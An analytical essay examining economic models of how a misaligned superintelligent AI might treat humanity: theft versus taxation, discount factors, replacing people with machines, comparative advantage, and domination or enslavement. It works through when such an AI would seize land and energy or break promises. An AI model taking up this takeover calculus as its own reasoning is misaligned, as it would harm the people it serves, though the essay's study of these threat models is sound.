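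Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. If it steals everything, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI may gain more by skimming, or taking little enough that people stay. Suppose it can steal 100 this year and then get 10 a year from whatever remains, or skim 40 every year. It should skim if it values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's. This "market for theft", as Thompson calls it, works only if the rivals don't cooperate with one another and people can leave. People can take their skills and some machines with them, but they can't move fixed assets such as a zinc mine.

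Suppose a single AI has no rivals and rules everyone, leaving people no choices. If it takes everything, they will have less reason to produce anything next year, so a patient AI would tax them instead. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a bandit who controls a territory may rob its people less than bandits who are only passing through.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take something and no interest in people's future. If people have a warehouse full of zinc, it will take all of it. They can respond by producing only what they need, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc must then pay in advance. If zinc is worth 50 to it after payment and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay if the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40 per cent. Thompson based this case on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

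He describes payment in advance as the bleakest case, but in his model people do better under it than when the AI taxes them, because he lets them refuse to produce only when the AI pays in advance. Refusing may also be hard. Millions of people would have to keep their production low, though each could gain by secretly making more, and the AI would have to be unable to mine the zinc itself or force people to work.

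Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape it, and the AI is too short-sighted to care about what they will produce later. On this view, misalignment and great strength aren't enough for catastrophe.

### A ruler that lives on taxes

The case of the single ruler is closest to an AI that exceeds all humans combined, and a simple example shows how much patience it requires. Suppose people would produce 100 a year if nobody taxed them, and produce less as the tax rises because they keep less of what they make. At a tax rate of t they produce 100(1 − t), so the AI collects

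revenue = 100 × t × (1 − t)

If the AI takes 20 per cent of what people produce, it gets 16. At 50 per cent it gets 25, and at 80 per cent it gets 16 again. It gets the most by taking half. People then produce 50, hand over 25 and keep 25.

The alternative is to seize 100 once, after which people produce nothing. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, meaning the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain today. Taxes of 25 a year, starting now, are worth 25 / (1 − δ), so restraint is better if

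25 / (1 − δ) > 100, or δ > 0.75

An AI that values 100 next year as much as 80 today has a discount factor of 0.8, so it passes this test. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would pass easily, because it could be backed up and would have no natural lifespan.

The threshold depends on how much the AI could seize. If people already pay the tax, they have only 50 in a given year, and the threshold falls to 0.5. But people also have houses, factories and savings worth several years of output. If the AI could seize 400, it would need a discount factor above about 0.94 to gain more by trading.

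A long life doesn't guarantee patience either. If an immortal AI could invest 100 now and have 140 next year, it would prefer 100 now to anything less than 140 next year. In this example, it should seize everything if its investments grow by more than a third a year. The world's AI computing power has been growing much faster than that, though not every investment in it would earn such a return.

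The AI might also expect to lose power. If a rival has a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing it each year, it should value next year's taxes at no more than 70 per cent of this year's. Rival AIs help people who can flee to them, but they can also lead a ruler to take more now by threatening its future income.

### When the land is worth more without people

So far the example assumes that the AI gets nothing after a seizure. But people live on land and use energy, and the AI could put both to work itself. Suppose it can earn k a year from them, starting the year after it removes the people. Restraint is then better only if

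δ × (100 − k) > 75

| What the AI earns each year without people | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.75 |
| 10 | above 0.83 |
| 20 | above 0.94 |
| 25 or more | no discount factor is high enough |

Once the AI can earn more than 25 a year without people, its patience increases the risk to them instead of protecting them, because a patient AI gives more weight to the extra income it would get in every future year.

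The AI can gain by replacing people even if its machines are less productive than they are. Under the tax, people produce 50 a year and keep half, so the AI gets 25. If its machines would produce 30 from the same land and energy after their own running costs, replacing the people would raise the AI's income from 25 to 30, even though total output would fall.

Thompson's argument therefore also requires human output to stay worth having. He defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. The AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but it would leave the mining to them if its computing power were worth more designing spacecraft. For now, he has a much simpler defence, which is that AI physically depends on people. That defence would fail if robots could do all the work.

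### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Comparative advantage explains why it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Alice is twice as fast.

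An AI might hire people for the same reason. Suppose it could fix a server itself, using computing time that would otherwise earn it $20. A person might need all day for the same repair but would use none of the AI's computing time. The AI gains by paying anything less than $20, and a person with no better offer gains by accepting.

But the wage may be too low to live on. If a day's food and housing cost $30, perhaps because AI-run businesses have bid up the price of land and energy, the person can't survive on $20. Comparative advantage means that two parties can both gain by trading, but one party's work may still not pay for what it needs to stay alive, and the other might gain even more by taking its land.

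In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against the view that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky noted that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. An AI would sell people their sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than what it could make from the same light.

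He gives horses as an example of workers whom comparative advantage didn't protect. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it no longer covered the cost of their feed and stabling.

One reply is that people and AI may not compete for the same scarce resource. According to Salib and Goldstein, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI's time will be so valuable that people will still have plenty of well-paid work. They think this can hold if AI is limited by something people don't need, such as computer chips. An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips could pay people well for work that saves it computing time, and it would still want more chips however smart it became. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

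Comparative advantage is a better argument for some periods than for others. While factories can't make chips fast enough, people may be very useful to an AI. An AI that kept adding chips would eventually need more energy or land to run them, and would then compete with people for things they can't live without.

People could also live on income from property instead of wages, such as rent from a field the AI used or dividends from a power company that supplied it. That would work as long as the AI respected their ownership. In these models it does so only because people can punish theft or produce something it wants, so owners who could do neither would be relying on its goodwill.

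Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied that an AI might spare people for reasons unrelated to trade. If it cared about them even slightly, it might give up a billionth of the Sun's light to keep them alive. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks extinction is certain if trade fails. But it depends on the AI's values, and the argument from trade was supposed to work regardless of them. Leaving Earth alone would also mean giving up much more at first, when nearly everything the AI could reach was still on Earth.

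### Survival without freedom

An AI that permanently taxes people at 50 per cent has a reason to keep them alive and productive. It also decides how much they keep, and they can neither vote it out nor leave. This is domination, even if the AI kills nobody and people live better than they do now. The catastrophe Thompson argues against is total plunder, and his argument can succeed without showing that people would be free.

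He accepts that his model also fits slavery. An AI that owned people would still want them to be productive, so he expects it to provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough, and to avoid pointless cruelty. Those who produced too little to pay for their upkeep, such as the very old, would have no such protection.

The tax example suggests that slavery could be more profitable than taxation. The AI collects only 25 because people work less when it takes more. If it could force them to produce 100 and let them keep 25 to live on, it would get 75 a year. It would then prefer this income to a single seizure of 100 as long as its discount factor was above 0.25. An AI that could force people to work would therefore have more reason to keep them alive, but less reason to let them choose how to live.

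Forced labour may work badly for jobs that need ideas or care, because an overseer can't easily tell whether someone is doing their best. Thompson also thinks an AI might limit its own power so that people would produce more. If it fixed the tax at 50 per cent and people trusted it, they might build better mines and raise output from 50 to 70, which would bring the AI 35 a year instead of 25. Human rulers have sometimes accepted such limits, but their subjects could often refuse to lend money to a ruler who broke a promise, or rebel. People who couldn't punish an AI would have to trust that keeping its promise remained profitable, and once they had built the mines, the AI would have more to gain by breaking that promise.
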